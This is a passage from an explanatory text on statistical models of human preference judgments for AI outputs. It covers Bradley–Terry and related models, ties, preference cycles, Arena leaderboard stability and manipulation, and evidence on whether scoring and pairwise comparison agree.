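where q is latent quality and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

Most AI researchers now use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929. It gives each competitor a score s:

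P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds of winning:

s_A − s_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The two models make nearly the same predictions, but Bradley–Terry is easier to compute. On a leaderboard, the competitors are AI models, and each gets one score for all prompts. In training from human feedback, the competitors are single outputs, and the reward model learns to score them so that the gaps between scores match the raters' choices.

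Suppose model A beats model B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The gap between A and B is ln(70/30) = 0.85, and the gap between B and C is ln(60/40) = 0.41. The gaps add, so A should be about 1.25 ahead of C and beat it 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Thurstone's formula also gives 78%.

Now suppose raters compare A with C, and A wins only 55 of 100. If a single score per model were enough to explain the votes, a mismatch this large would occur by chance fewer than five times in 1,000. More likely, people judge these pairs in different ways, perhaps because C is strong in something that B lacks. With only 20 comparisons per pair, the same percentages would be weak evidence of this, since such a mismatch would occur by chance about one time in five. Software will return scores in either case. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 300 votes predicts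 win rates of 62%, 52% and 63%, while the actual rates were 70%, 60% and 55%.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 direct contests that had a winner, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Across all the votes, contests between two versions of one model were as lopsided as Bradley–Terry would predict for a score gap 37% larger. The figure was 26% for different sizes of one generation and 12% for other models from the same company. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025, with wider margins of error.

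Thurstone's model can explain why the better of two sibling models wins more often than their scores predict. Siblings share habits of wording and layout, so a voter's taste for that style raises or lowers both impressions together and cancels out when the voter compares them. With less noise in the comparison, the voter picks the better sibling more often. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. But a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one should look at direct votes between them, because the difference in their scores gives a win rate too close to 50%.

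### What wins and losses leave out

Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted win rate the same. A leaderboard therefore has to fix one score arbitrarily. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, set one Mixtral model's score at 1,114 and measured the others relative to it, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

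A high score therefore does not mean that an output is good. Suppose the polished paracetamol answer, with its false limit of 6 grams a day, is compared with answers that allow 10 or 12 grams. It could win every comparison and still be dangerous. To find out whether the best output is good enough, a designer has to ask raters a separate question about it or include an output of known quality in the comparisons.

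The comparisons must also link all the competitors. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D, the data contain no information about the gap between the two groups. Adding a few comparisons of B with C makes a full ranking possible, but any estimate of how A compares with D then depends on those few votes, however many votes the other pairs have.

Pairwise choices can also hide the importance of a difference that most raters fail to see. Suppose 20% of raters know the daily limit of paracetamol and choose the short, correct answer, while the rest see no difference and split evenly. The short answer wins 60% of the votes. Two correct answers might also split 60 to 40 because one has a slightly better opening sentence. Bradley–Terry assigns both pairs a gap of 0.41, although the error in the first pair could put someone in hospital and the difference in the second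 is trivial.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because hidden", where raters pay little attention to the difference between outputs, from those that are "hard because close", where the outputs differ little in value. In its model, the log odds of a choice equal the true gap in value multiplied by the attention raters give to it, plus any default habit, such as favouring a familiar format. Xing proves that win rates alone cannot separate these three factors, so collecting more votes would only measure a 60% win rate more precisely. When attention is already low, halving it also roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to establish which output is better. Changing the task, for instance by giving raters a reference answer, may therefore help more than collecting more votes.

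Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example that converts figures from Xing's paper into votes, A is truly the best and C the worst, but the difference between B and C is far easier to see than the difference between A and either of them.

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 88 to 12 |

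When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks competitors by their total wins. B has 128 wins, A has 120 and C has 52, so B comes first even though most raters preferred A to B. If raters had compared A with B twice as often and preferred A at the same rate, A would have come first. How often each pair is compared can therefore change the winner. When the Bradley–Terry model fits, this can happen only by chance.

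### Ties and degrees of preference

Under forced choice, a rater must pick a winner even when the outputs seem equally good, so some wins come from guesses or habits, such as picking the output on the left. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), listeners compared recordings of speech on five qualities, including timing and emotion, and chose "tie" in 55.1% of those judgments. For the overall verdict, they had to pick a winner.

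Raters with opposing preferences can produce a near-even split under forced choice, so such a split does not show that raters are indifferent. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a model trained for extended reasoning and one from a model without that training. The reasoning models won 55.2% of the votes, but this average concealed different tastes. Individual readers chose them between 36.7% and 80% of the time, and agreement among readers was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.070). Researchers can detect such differences only if they know who cast each vote, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that Arena's public data do not identify voters.

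If the task allows ties, the win rate depends on how the analyst counts them. Suppose A wins 10 comparisons, loses 5 and ties 85. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 67%, based only on the 15 comparisons in which raters saw a difference. Counting each tie as half a win gives 52.5% across all 100 comparisons. Arena has used the second method.

A third way is to model ties as a separate outcome. In the Davidson model, the chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the ratio

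e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

where d is the gap between the scores and ν measures how readily raters call a tie. With ν = 1 and two equal competitors, each outcome has a chance of one third. If A is ahead by 1, the chances are about 51%, 31% and 19%.

Separating the tendency to tie from the strength of preference matters in practice. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model ended in ties more often than votes between unrelated models (44% versus 35%), but were more lopsided when they didn't tie. The estimated difference in lopsidedness was 37% when they dropped ties, 21% with Davidson's model and 19% when they counted ties as half wins.

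Tie buttons bring back some of the personal thresholds that comparison was supposed to avoid, since one rater may call a tie what another calls a narrow win. Graded answers, such as "slightly" and "strongly" better, add more thresholds. A rater who rarely says "strongly" will make gaps look smaller. Unlike severe scoring, this habit favours neither output if the rater applies it equally in both directions. Huang and colleagues recommend that leaderboards collect more than a choice, such as how confident voters are.

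Unlike the other options, the "both bad" button records a judgment about quality itself. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* excludes those votes before fitting the scores. This is a reasonable way to rank models, but it discards the only votes that could show that both models in a comparison are failing.

### When preferences go in a circle

Suppose three readers rank three stories. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each reader is consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce the group's choices. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three stories the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

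One person can also produce a cycle by judging one pair on accuracy, the next on style and the last on length. Fang and colleagues explain that the model is restricted because it has only n − 1 gaps to describe the n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates among n competitors. With ten competitors, it has nine gaps to describe 45 win rates.

Real votes contain some cycles, though not many. Xing examined 15,001 votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena and found that 4.2% of the pattern was cyclic, meaning that scores can't represent it. Chance alone would have produced about 2.5%. Xing cautions that this doesn't prove that limited attention is the cause, because combining votes from many people and prompts can create cycles by itself. Bakshi and colleagues add that votes between near-copies are unusually lopsided, which is a reason to doubt that attention is the main problem. If it were, those votes should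 be unusually close to even, because near-copies are hard to tell apart.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, propose giving up the single ranking. They start from a voting-theory method that finds a mixture of models such that a model drawn at random from it loses to no competitor on average. Such a mixture always exists, even when preferences form a cycle. For Arena votes as a whole, it consisted of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they instead looked for the mixture that performed best in its weakest of four language groups, it contained four models. This result concerns differences between groups of users more than cycles, and it suggests that readers who write in a different language from most voters should be wary of the overall winner.

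### Why choosing between two can be more accurate

Suppose d′ is 1, so perceived quality averages 0 for bad outputs and 1 for good ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A rater who sees one output at a time, half of them good, does best with a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the averages. A judgment is wrong only if noise moves the impression by more than 0.5 in the wrong direction, so the rater is correct with probability

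Φ(0.5) = 69%

Now the rater sees one good and one bad output together and has to pick the good one. The choice is correct whenever the perceived difference is above zero. That difference averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, so the rater is correct with probability

Φ(1 / √2) = Φ(0.71) = 76%

The distance from the average to the point of error has doubled, from 0.5 to 1, while the noise has grown by a factor of only 1.41. Comparing outputs also doesn't require a threshold, which a rater could set too high or too low. Ana and Ben have different thresholds but the same d′ of 1.5, so both would pick the better of two outputs 86% of the time.

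Comparison is even more accurate if the same mood or taste affects both impressions. When the noise in the two impressions has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1 and accuracy rises to 84%.

Comparing requires the rater to read two outputs to give one answer. Suppose the rater instead gives a yes-or-no judgment on each output. If only one gets a yes, we treat it as the better output, and if both get the same answer, we toss a coin. This method finds the better output 69% of the time, so comparing is still more accurate for the same amount of reading. However, the two separate judgments also provide evidence about whether both outputs are bad.

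The advantage disappears if the rater can report each impression exactly, on a very fine scale. The better output then gets the higher score 76% of the time, just as it wins 76% of direct comparisons. Under this model, comparing can beat precise scoring only if people's judgments are less noisy when they compare.

### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested whether people's judgments are less noisy when they compare items than when they give each one a number. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers for each task. Some workers gave a number for each item, while others saw items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value. To compare the two groups, the researchers converted the numbers into choices by taking two consecutive items and counting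 the one with the higher number as the worker's pick.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Relevance of an image to a search | 31% | 35% |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% |

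The image and tagline tasks had no correct answers, so their figures measure how often workers disagreed with one another. Comparing was less noisy than scoring in six of the seven tasks, by a wide margin for circles and notes but a narrow one for spelling. It was slightly noisier for taglines, the task most like judging AI text. Workers finished the comparison version of every task sooner, but that version put the same questions into pairs and apparently asked for fewer answers, so the times do not show that one comparison is quicker than one score.

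A choice between two items contains less information than a numerical rating, so comparisons can be less accurate overall even if each answer is less noisy. Shah and colleagues worked out how accurately each method recovers the items' underlying qualities after many judgments. As judgments accumulate, the error shrinks at the same rate for both methods, and as items are added, it grows at the same rate for both. Comparisons are therefore more accurate if their noise is sufficiently lower than that of ratings. How much lower it must be depends on how widely the items differ, but not on the number of items or judgments.

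Their proofs leave a wide range of noise levels in which either method might be more accurate. For outputs of similar quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a more definite rule. Comparing outputs yields more accurate scores for the same number of judgments if the variance of the noise in a comparison is less than about 64% of the variance of the noise in the difference between two separate scores. If reading takes up most of a rater's time, the limit drops to 32%, because the rater could score two outputs in the time it takes to compare them.

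The researchers also combined the answers of five workers at a time in three of the tasks. Comparing items instead of scoring them roughly halved the squared error for distances between cities, reduced it modestly for piano notes and made no real difference for spelling. It recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, recommends collecting a few judgments of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing a method.

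Such items are scarce for most AI outputs. For their legal test, Yang and colleagues instead used outputs that deliberately differed in quality. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order better than their rubric scores did.

### Judging fewer pairs, or more outputs at once

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Only n − 1 pairs are needed to link n models, so researchers have to choose which pairs to compare.

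A study of 21 models of similar quality, with 100 votes for each pair it includes, could arrange its comparisons in a chain or a star. In a chain, raters compare the first model with the second, the second with the third, and so on, so the gap in quality between the first and last models is the sum of 20 estimates, each with its own error. In a star, raters compare every other model with one reference model, so the gap between any two of the others depends on only two estimates. Both designs use 20 pairs and 2,000 votes, but the variance of the error is ten times as large for the first and last models in the chain as for two non-reference models in the star.

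A star design, which compares every model only with a single reference model, works poorly if the reference is badly chosen. If every other model beats the reference 98% of the time, the votes are little help in working out which model is best. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues favour a sparse network in which each model is compared with only a few others, but no large group of models has only a few links to the rest. An unusual result for one pair distorts the ranking less in such a network than in a star or a chain.

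Adaptive pairing uses the votes so far to decide which pair to show next. Under Bradley–Terry, the information in a vote is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the first competitor wins. That product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when the favourite wins 95% of the time, so a vote on an even match is about five times as informative. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes how Arena favours pairs that should reduce the uncertainty in its scores. But if one score per model doesn't fit the votes, changing which pairs voters see can also change the ranking, as in Xing's example.

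Raters can also rank several outputs at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such rankings. Each output has a strength, which is e raised to the power of its score, and the probability that raters place it first is its share of the total strength. The model then removes the winner and repeats the calculation for second place. In the example at the start of this section, A, B and C have strengths of 3.5, 1.5 and 1. A comes first with probability 3.5/6 = 58%, and B then beats C with probability 1.5/2.5 = 60%, so the full order A, B, C has a probability of 35%.

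The calculation assumes that adding an output never changes the odds between the others. If we add an exact copy of A, the strengths total 9.5, and the chance that A or its copy comes first rises from 58% to 7/9.5 = 74%, although the rater has nothing better to choose from. But a copy should take votes mostly from A. Bakshi and colleagues saw this pattern when language models chose among three answers, most clearly in results combined across prompts. Rankings of several samples from one AI model may therefore fit Plackett–Luce badly.

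Longer lists also make the judgment harder. Shah and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options, but that advice is not about outputs that are each several pages long.

In best-worst scaling, raters choose only the best and the worst output in a set. With four outputs, these two choices settle five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. A simple score for each output is the number of times raters chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, all divided by the number of sets in which it appeared. Raters don't have to rank the middle outputs, where differences are often smallest.

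The five results are not as good as five separate comparisons because their errors are linked. If the rater misreads A and wrongly picks it as best, three of the five may be wrong. The rater also still has to read all four outputs, so the method suits short material, such as headlines or single sentences, better than long reports.

### How stable a place on a leaderboard is

Models next to each other in Arena's ranking can have very close scores. On its scale, a gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model has odds of about ten to one of winning. A gap of 5 points therefore predicts a win rate of 50.7%, and distinguishing that reliably from an even match would take about 19,000 votes between the two models.

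Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. Both were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it overtook the leader, GPT-4-0125-preview. Surprising results have the most influence because a vote's effect on the scores depends on how far the result is from the prediction. A loss with a predicted probability of 5% lowers a score almost twice as much as a loss in an even match.

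The finding shows that the two leaders were nearly tied, not that the whole ranking is arbitrary. The same test on basketball results changed the top team after removing 17 of 109,892 games. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that changing a few votes at random hardly affected the order, and they had to search for the most influential votes to have a larger effect.

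MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert raters, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%, to change the top-ranked model. They attribute this stability to the questions and the experts. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the gap between the top models may simply have been larger.

Someone who wanted to manipulate a leaderboard could also search for influential votes. In the same Chatbot Arena data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change the top-ranked model by reversing three votes or adding nine. On average across their datasets, producing a new order that held beyond the margins of error took about 13 times as many votes. A leaderboard that shows models with overlapping margins as tied is therefore harder, but not impossible, to manipulate. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even an impartial site can be manipulated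 as long as it uses Bradley–Terry.

Other criticisms concern how a ranking site treats competing models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarises a 2025 investigation by Singh and colleagues, who found that Chatbot Arena sampled closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. They also found that some companies had tested many private variants and published only the best.

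Private testing can raise a score without any improvement in the model. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Scoring the released model only on new votes would remove this advantage, but not the benefit of having learned what Arena's voters like.

Uneven sampling affects scores less directly. If Bradley–Terry fits, extra votes make a model's score more precise but do not push it up or down. If it doesn't fit, the score also depends on the mix of opponents, as it did when extra votes between A and B changed the winner. Sites can give less weight to votes from frequently sampled pairs, a correction that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* applies to Arena's data. This stops those pairs from dominating the fit, but one score per model still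 cannot describe preferences that need more than one.

Adding or removing competitors can also move a model up or down the ranking, even if no one has cast a new vote on it. Khalaf and colleagues note that duplicating a model can change the ranking of the others. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model, along with all its votes, could reorder much of the list.

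## Whether scores and comparisons agree about the same outputs

A rater who scores one answer 5 and another 3 should pick the first when the two appear side by side. In models of scoring and choosing, both judgments come from the same noisy impressions of quality, so they should mostly favor the same answers. Researchers can test this by collecting both kinds of judgment on the same outputs. They convert the scores into choices, treating the higher score as the winner and equal scores as a tie, and measure how often these choices match the ones raters made directly.

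### What "60% inconsistent" consists of

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) examined whether scores and comparisons agree about the same AI outputs. The researchers took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge them. Four workers scored each response on its own from 1 to 7. Four workers chose between the two responses in each pair, with an "equally good/bad" option that they were told to use sparingly. The researchers combined three workers' answers in each format. Scores and comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs, and the researchers called the rest inconsistent.

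That 60% includes reversals, where the two protocols give opposite winners, and one-sided ties, where one protocol gives a winner and the other a tie. The table compares the actual shares with those we would expect if the two protocols' results were independent but each protocol kept its overall rates of wins and ties.

| Result for a pair | Actual | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 40.6% | 33.1% |
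| Tie in one protocol only | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 20.4% |

Outright contradictions therefore make up about a quarter of the mismatches. But agreement is also poor once we correct it for chance:

κ = (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331) = 0.11

Scores and comparisons both produced a winner for 41.5% of the pairs, and the winner was the same in 66% of those cases. Chance agreement would be 50%.

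Of the 26 workers, 13 gave the scores and the other 13 made the comparisons, so some of the mismatch must come from differences between the people rather than between the formats. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as if the same annotators had worked in both formats, which would make the result much more striking than it is.

Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth worker's comparisons matched the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half a match. Counted the same way, scores and comparisons match 63.1% of the time. Agreement was therefore no lower when both the format and the people changed than when only the person changed. However, 62.7% is a slightly low baseline, because one person's answer is less steady than a verdict from three. If the format made no difference, two panels of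 three should have matched more often than that, so the format may have an effect of unknown size.

GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its scores and comparisons agreed on 42.0% of the pairs and favored opposite responses on 8.9%. A single judge can therefore be just as inconsistent by this measure, although the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the responses changed the model's choice.

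### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people both score and compare AI responses. They recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course and trained them for an hour. The material was 720 pairs of responses, half from conversations that tested helpfulness and half from conversations that tested harmlessness. Each student scored about 80 responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a new order, compared the same responses in pairs. Two students judged each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

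| Who is compared | Same answer | Tie in one only | Opposite winners | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, both scoring | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two raters, both comparing | 59% | 22% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One rater, scoring and comparing | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.50 |

Raters agreed with one another about equally well in the two formats. Comparing outputs led to fewer cases where only one rater called a tie, but more where raters picked opposite winners. Students who switched formats agreed with their own earlier answers at least as often as with another student who had used the same format.

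Dsouza and Kovatchev interpret the last row differently. They describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement within one, and conclude that scoring and comparing may measure different things. But it is weaker only after they remove the items on which two raters disagreed most. Removing those items raises agreement between raters almost by definition, while doing little to raise a rater's agreement with themselves.

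What the 60% means depends on a number the study did not collect, which is how often the same student would give the same answer to the same question twice. If students repeated only 60% of their comparisons, switching format would have cost nothing. If they repeated 85%, it would have cost a good deal. The same reasoning works with correlations. Psychologists estimate how closely two measures would correlate without noise as

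correlation across formats / √(repeat correlation for scores × repeat correlation for comparisons)

The correlation between scores and comparisons was 0.55. If each format also correlated 0.55 with its own repeat, correcting for this inconsistency would raise the figure to 1, and the two formats would measure the same thing. If each repeat correlation were 0.80, the corrected figure would be 0.69, and the formats would measure partly different things. A proper test therefore needs the same people to repeat both tasks, with enough time in between to forget their answers.

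*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants use what they remember about a person, includes a small repeat test of comparisons alone. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better". With so few judgments, the overall figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. It also leaves out pairs that participants first called even, so we can't subtract the students' 60% from it. Still, if people repeat only about two thirds of their choices when the format stays the same, most of the students' inconsistency could be ordinary noise.

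### Why different items divide raters

Dsouza and Kovatchev also identified the most divisive items, those on which two raters' answers were at least three steps apart. The lists for scoring and comparing overlapped by only 0.25, where 1 means identical lists. Unrelated lists of that size would overlap by 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers conclude that difficulty depends more on task design than on the item.

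Differences in how harshly raters score could produce this pattern without any change in what people value. Suppose one rater scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 2 and 1. The pair looks highly divisive because the scores differ by three points on each answer, yet the raters agree about which answer is better. Conversely, two raters may both give two good answers a 4, then pick different winners with some conviction when they have to compare them. Large disagreements between only two people are also partly due to chance, so even repeating the task in the same format would produce a different list.

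People sometimes agree with each other more when they compare items than when they score them. Zhao and colleagues had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. They both scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and aesthetic quality.

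On each aesthetic quality, an expert scored a painting once but compared it with others about 24 times. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal, so the extra judgments don't fully explain it. The advantage was largest for subjective qualities such as artistic conception, where a number from 1 to 5 may have little fixed meaning. In the students' task, each AI response appeared in only one pair, so the students could not build up a ranking from many comparisons.

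### Four methods on eight texts

Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared more formats but with only 20 participants, five per method. Participants judged eight short answers to one question about why a research institute runs listening tests, with one good and one bad answer from each of four models. They rated the answers on ten criteria, such as correctness and fluency, except in the best-worst task, which covered only honesty and comprehensibility.

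| Method | Order of the models, best first | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | 26 minutes |
| Yes or no | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | 33 minutes |
| Best and worst of four | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama 2, Luminous | 38 minutes |
| Pairwise comparison | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama 2, Mistral | 61 minutes |

GPT-4 came first every time, but the order of the other models varied. Popp and colleagues write that Mistral was always last, but it came second in their best-worst totals.

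We can learn little about the methods from either result. The three lower models were nearly level, with average scores of 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72 out of 5, so a few different answers from five people could have reordered them. GPT-4 led in large part because of how the researchers chose the texts. Both of its texts were sensible answers, whereas the bad text from Luminous was just the letters A to E in a list, which any method should identify as bad. Among single texts, the good one from Luminous came first in three of the four methods.

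Pairwise comparison took longest because participants compared every possible pair. Eight texts form 28 pairs, so with ten criteria each person answered 280 questions, while those who scored the texts answered 80. On average, each comparison took about 13 seconds and each score about 20 seconds. Comparing fewer pairs would have taken less time but given less evidence about each text.

Popp and colleagues estimated that detecting differences between the eight texts would take 13 participants with scoring, at a cost of €69, and 187 with pairwise comparison, at €2,297. These figures are too uncertain to plan a study with. The number of participants needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so if the results from five people made the differences look twice as large as they are, scoring would need 52 participants instead of 13. Including nonsense texts also made the differences unusually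 easy to detect. The researchers acknowledge that their groups were too small for meaningful comparisons between models and that they did not test whether people would give the same answers again. In May 2026, the group deposited the files of a follow-up study, *Selecting Human-Centered Evaluation Methods for Large Language Models*.

### How much coarse scales and noise explain

Scores and comparisons could disagree because a coarse scale hides small differences, because people are inconsistent from one occasion to the next, or because they weigh qualities differently when they see two outputs together.

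Coarse scales produce ties. Bansal and colleagues' workers gave about 80% of responses a score above 4, which left little room to separate them, and 40.8% of pairs tied on scores, compared with 30.9% in direct comparisons. Rounding also affects which pairs tie. In the paper's worked examples, the researchers averaged three workers' scores and rounded to a whole number. A response scored 5, 5 and 6 (average 5.33) ties with one scored 4, 5 and 5 (4.67), because both round to 5. It loses to one scored 5, 6 and 6 (5.67), which rounds to 6, although the gap between those averages is half as large.

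In one published example of inconsistency, workers scored one response 6, 7 and 5 and the other 7, 6 and 7, so the second had the higher rounded average, 7 to 6. In the comparison, the first response won by two votes to one, so a single changed vote would have removed the inconsistency.

A finer scale would not make the protocols agree much more often, however. If it broke every tie in the scores, and 60% of the newly broken ties matched the comparison whenever the comparison had a winner, overall agreement would rise only from 40.6% to about 44%. The gain would be small because the 13.3% of pairs that tied in both formats count as agreement now, but would then have a winner in one format and a tie in the other. Reversals would rise from 14% to about 25%, because some of the tied scores had been hiding preferences opposite to the comparison.

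We can extend the threshold model to both protocols to see whether noise could explain the rest. Under each protocol, the model assumes a perceived difference between two outputs and records a tie when that difference is small. We set the tie rates to 40.8% and 30.9% and let the perceived differences correlate across protocols. With a correlation of 0.26, the model predicts the same answer for 40.3% of pairs, a tie under only one protocol for 45.7%, and opposite winners for 14.0%. The actual figures were 40.6%, 45.0% and 14.2%.

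So the whole pattern fits a single weak correlation, and the high rate of one-sided ties needs no separate explanation. We can't tell from this fit why the correlation is weak. Noise, different tastes between the two groups of workers, or a real effect of the format could each have lowered it. The material probably contributed too, since both responses in every pair came from the same model and were often similar in quality.

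Bansal and colleagues found that scores and comparisons disagreed more often when the two outputs were close. Among pairs where one response scored higher, the average gap was 1.58 points when the comparison favored the same response and 1.28 when it favored the other. This pattern fits either noise or a modest change in what people value, because a small shift from either source could flip a close pair.

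### Seeing outputs together or apart

The psychologist Christopher Hsee gave the best-known reason to expect a real change. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) distinguished joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which different people each see one option. Some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with, so they carry less weight in separate evaluation.

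In an invented example, a tenant asks an AI system to list the obligations in a long lease. A smooth summary covers six obligations in clean prose, while a rough one covers eleven but contains two clumsy sentences. A rater thinks each extra obligation is worth 0.2 points and the clumsy sentences warrant a 0.5-point deduction.

A rater who compares the summaries side by side can see that the rough one covers five more obligations. Those are worth 1.0 point, so the rough summary wins by 0.5. A rater who sees only one summary and hasn't read the lease can't tell whether six obligations is nearly all of them or barely half. If coverage therefore affects the score only a fifth as much, the five extra obligations add 0.2 points, and the smooth summary scores 0.3 higher, even though the rater's values are the same. A list of every obligation in the lease would make coverage easy to judge even for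 a rater who sees only one summary.

Hsee tested the idea with 116 students, who said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, while those who saw only one offered more for the dictionary in good condition. The difference between the two situations was clear, but the evidence that students who saw only one dictionary valued the undamaged one more was weak (p = 0.1).

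In another experiment, 112 students set salaries for two programmers. One had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in a made-up computer language, and the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. The students knew what the grades meant but said they had little idea how much experience a given number of programs represented. When they saw only one candidate, they offered more to the one with better grades, but when they saw both, they offered slightly more to the one with more experience.

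Adding items to an option can even make people value it less when they evaluate it separately. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw sets of dishes separately judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken pieces. When people saw the two sets together, they judged the larger one more favourably.

These experiments kept the answer scale the same and changed only whether people saw items separately or together. Studies of AI outputs usually change both, by asking for a score on one output and a choice between two. Some evidence suggests that how items are shown matters more than how people answer. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports an experiment with gambles in which people favoured the riskier bets when they saw bets separately and the safer ones when they saw them together, whether they chose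 a bet or named a price.

In one test, Bansal and colleagues kept the scale constant by having people score both responses from 1 to 7 side by side. They turned these scores into choices and compared them with the separate scores. The two still disagreed on 58% of pairs. Seeing responses together may change how people judge them, but noisy raters and a scale that produces many ties could also explain the disagreement. Nobody measured how often separate scores would disagree with a second set of separate scores, so we can't tell whether seeing the responses together made a difference.

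The workers' written explanations weakly suggest that priorities differed between scoring and comparing. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on length and wording, and neither response followed them. Workers who scored each response on its own checked it against the instructions. They gave the longer response 2, 1 and 2, and the shorter one 4, 4 and 5. Workers who compared the responses preferred the longer one by two votes to one, and one who preferred it called the shorter response "kind of boring in comparison". The example fits Hsee's account, because rules are easy to check against a single response, while how boring a response seems may depend more on what it is compared with.

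However, this is one example with different people in each group, and the paper describes the general pattern inconsistently. Its abstract says that workers scored denser responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing, whereas in this example the denser response scored lower but won the comparison. Length also did not have different effects in the two formats. Preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words in the comparisons, and responses that scored 7 were about as long as those that scored 3.

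For a convincing test, researchers would need to predict the direction of the reversals in advance. They could vary a quality that is hard to judge alone, such as coverage, and one that is easy to judge, such as grammar, then ask the same people to score the outputs separately and together. Noise should cause reversals in both directions about equally often. If Hsee is right, the more complete but less grammatical output should consistently do better when people see both outputs than when they score each one alone.

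### When training and evaluation use the same format

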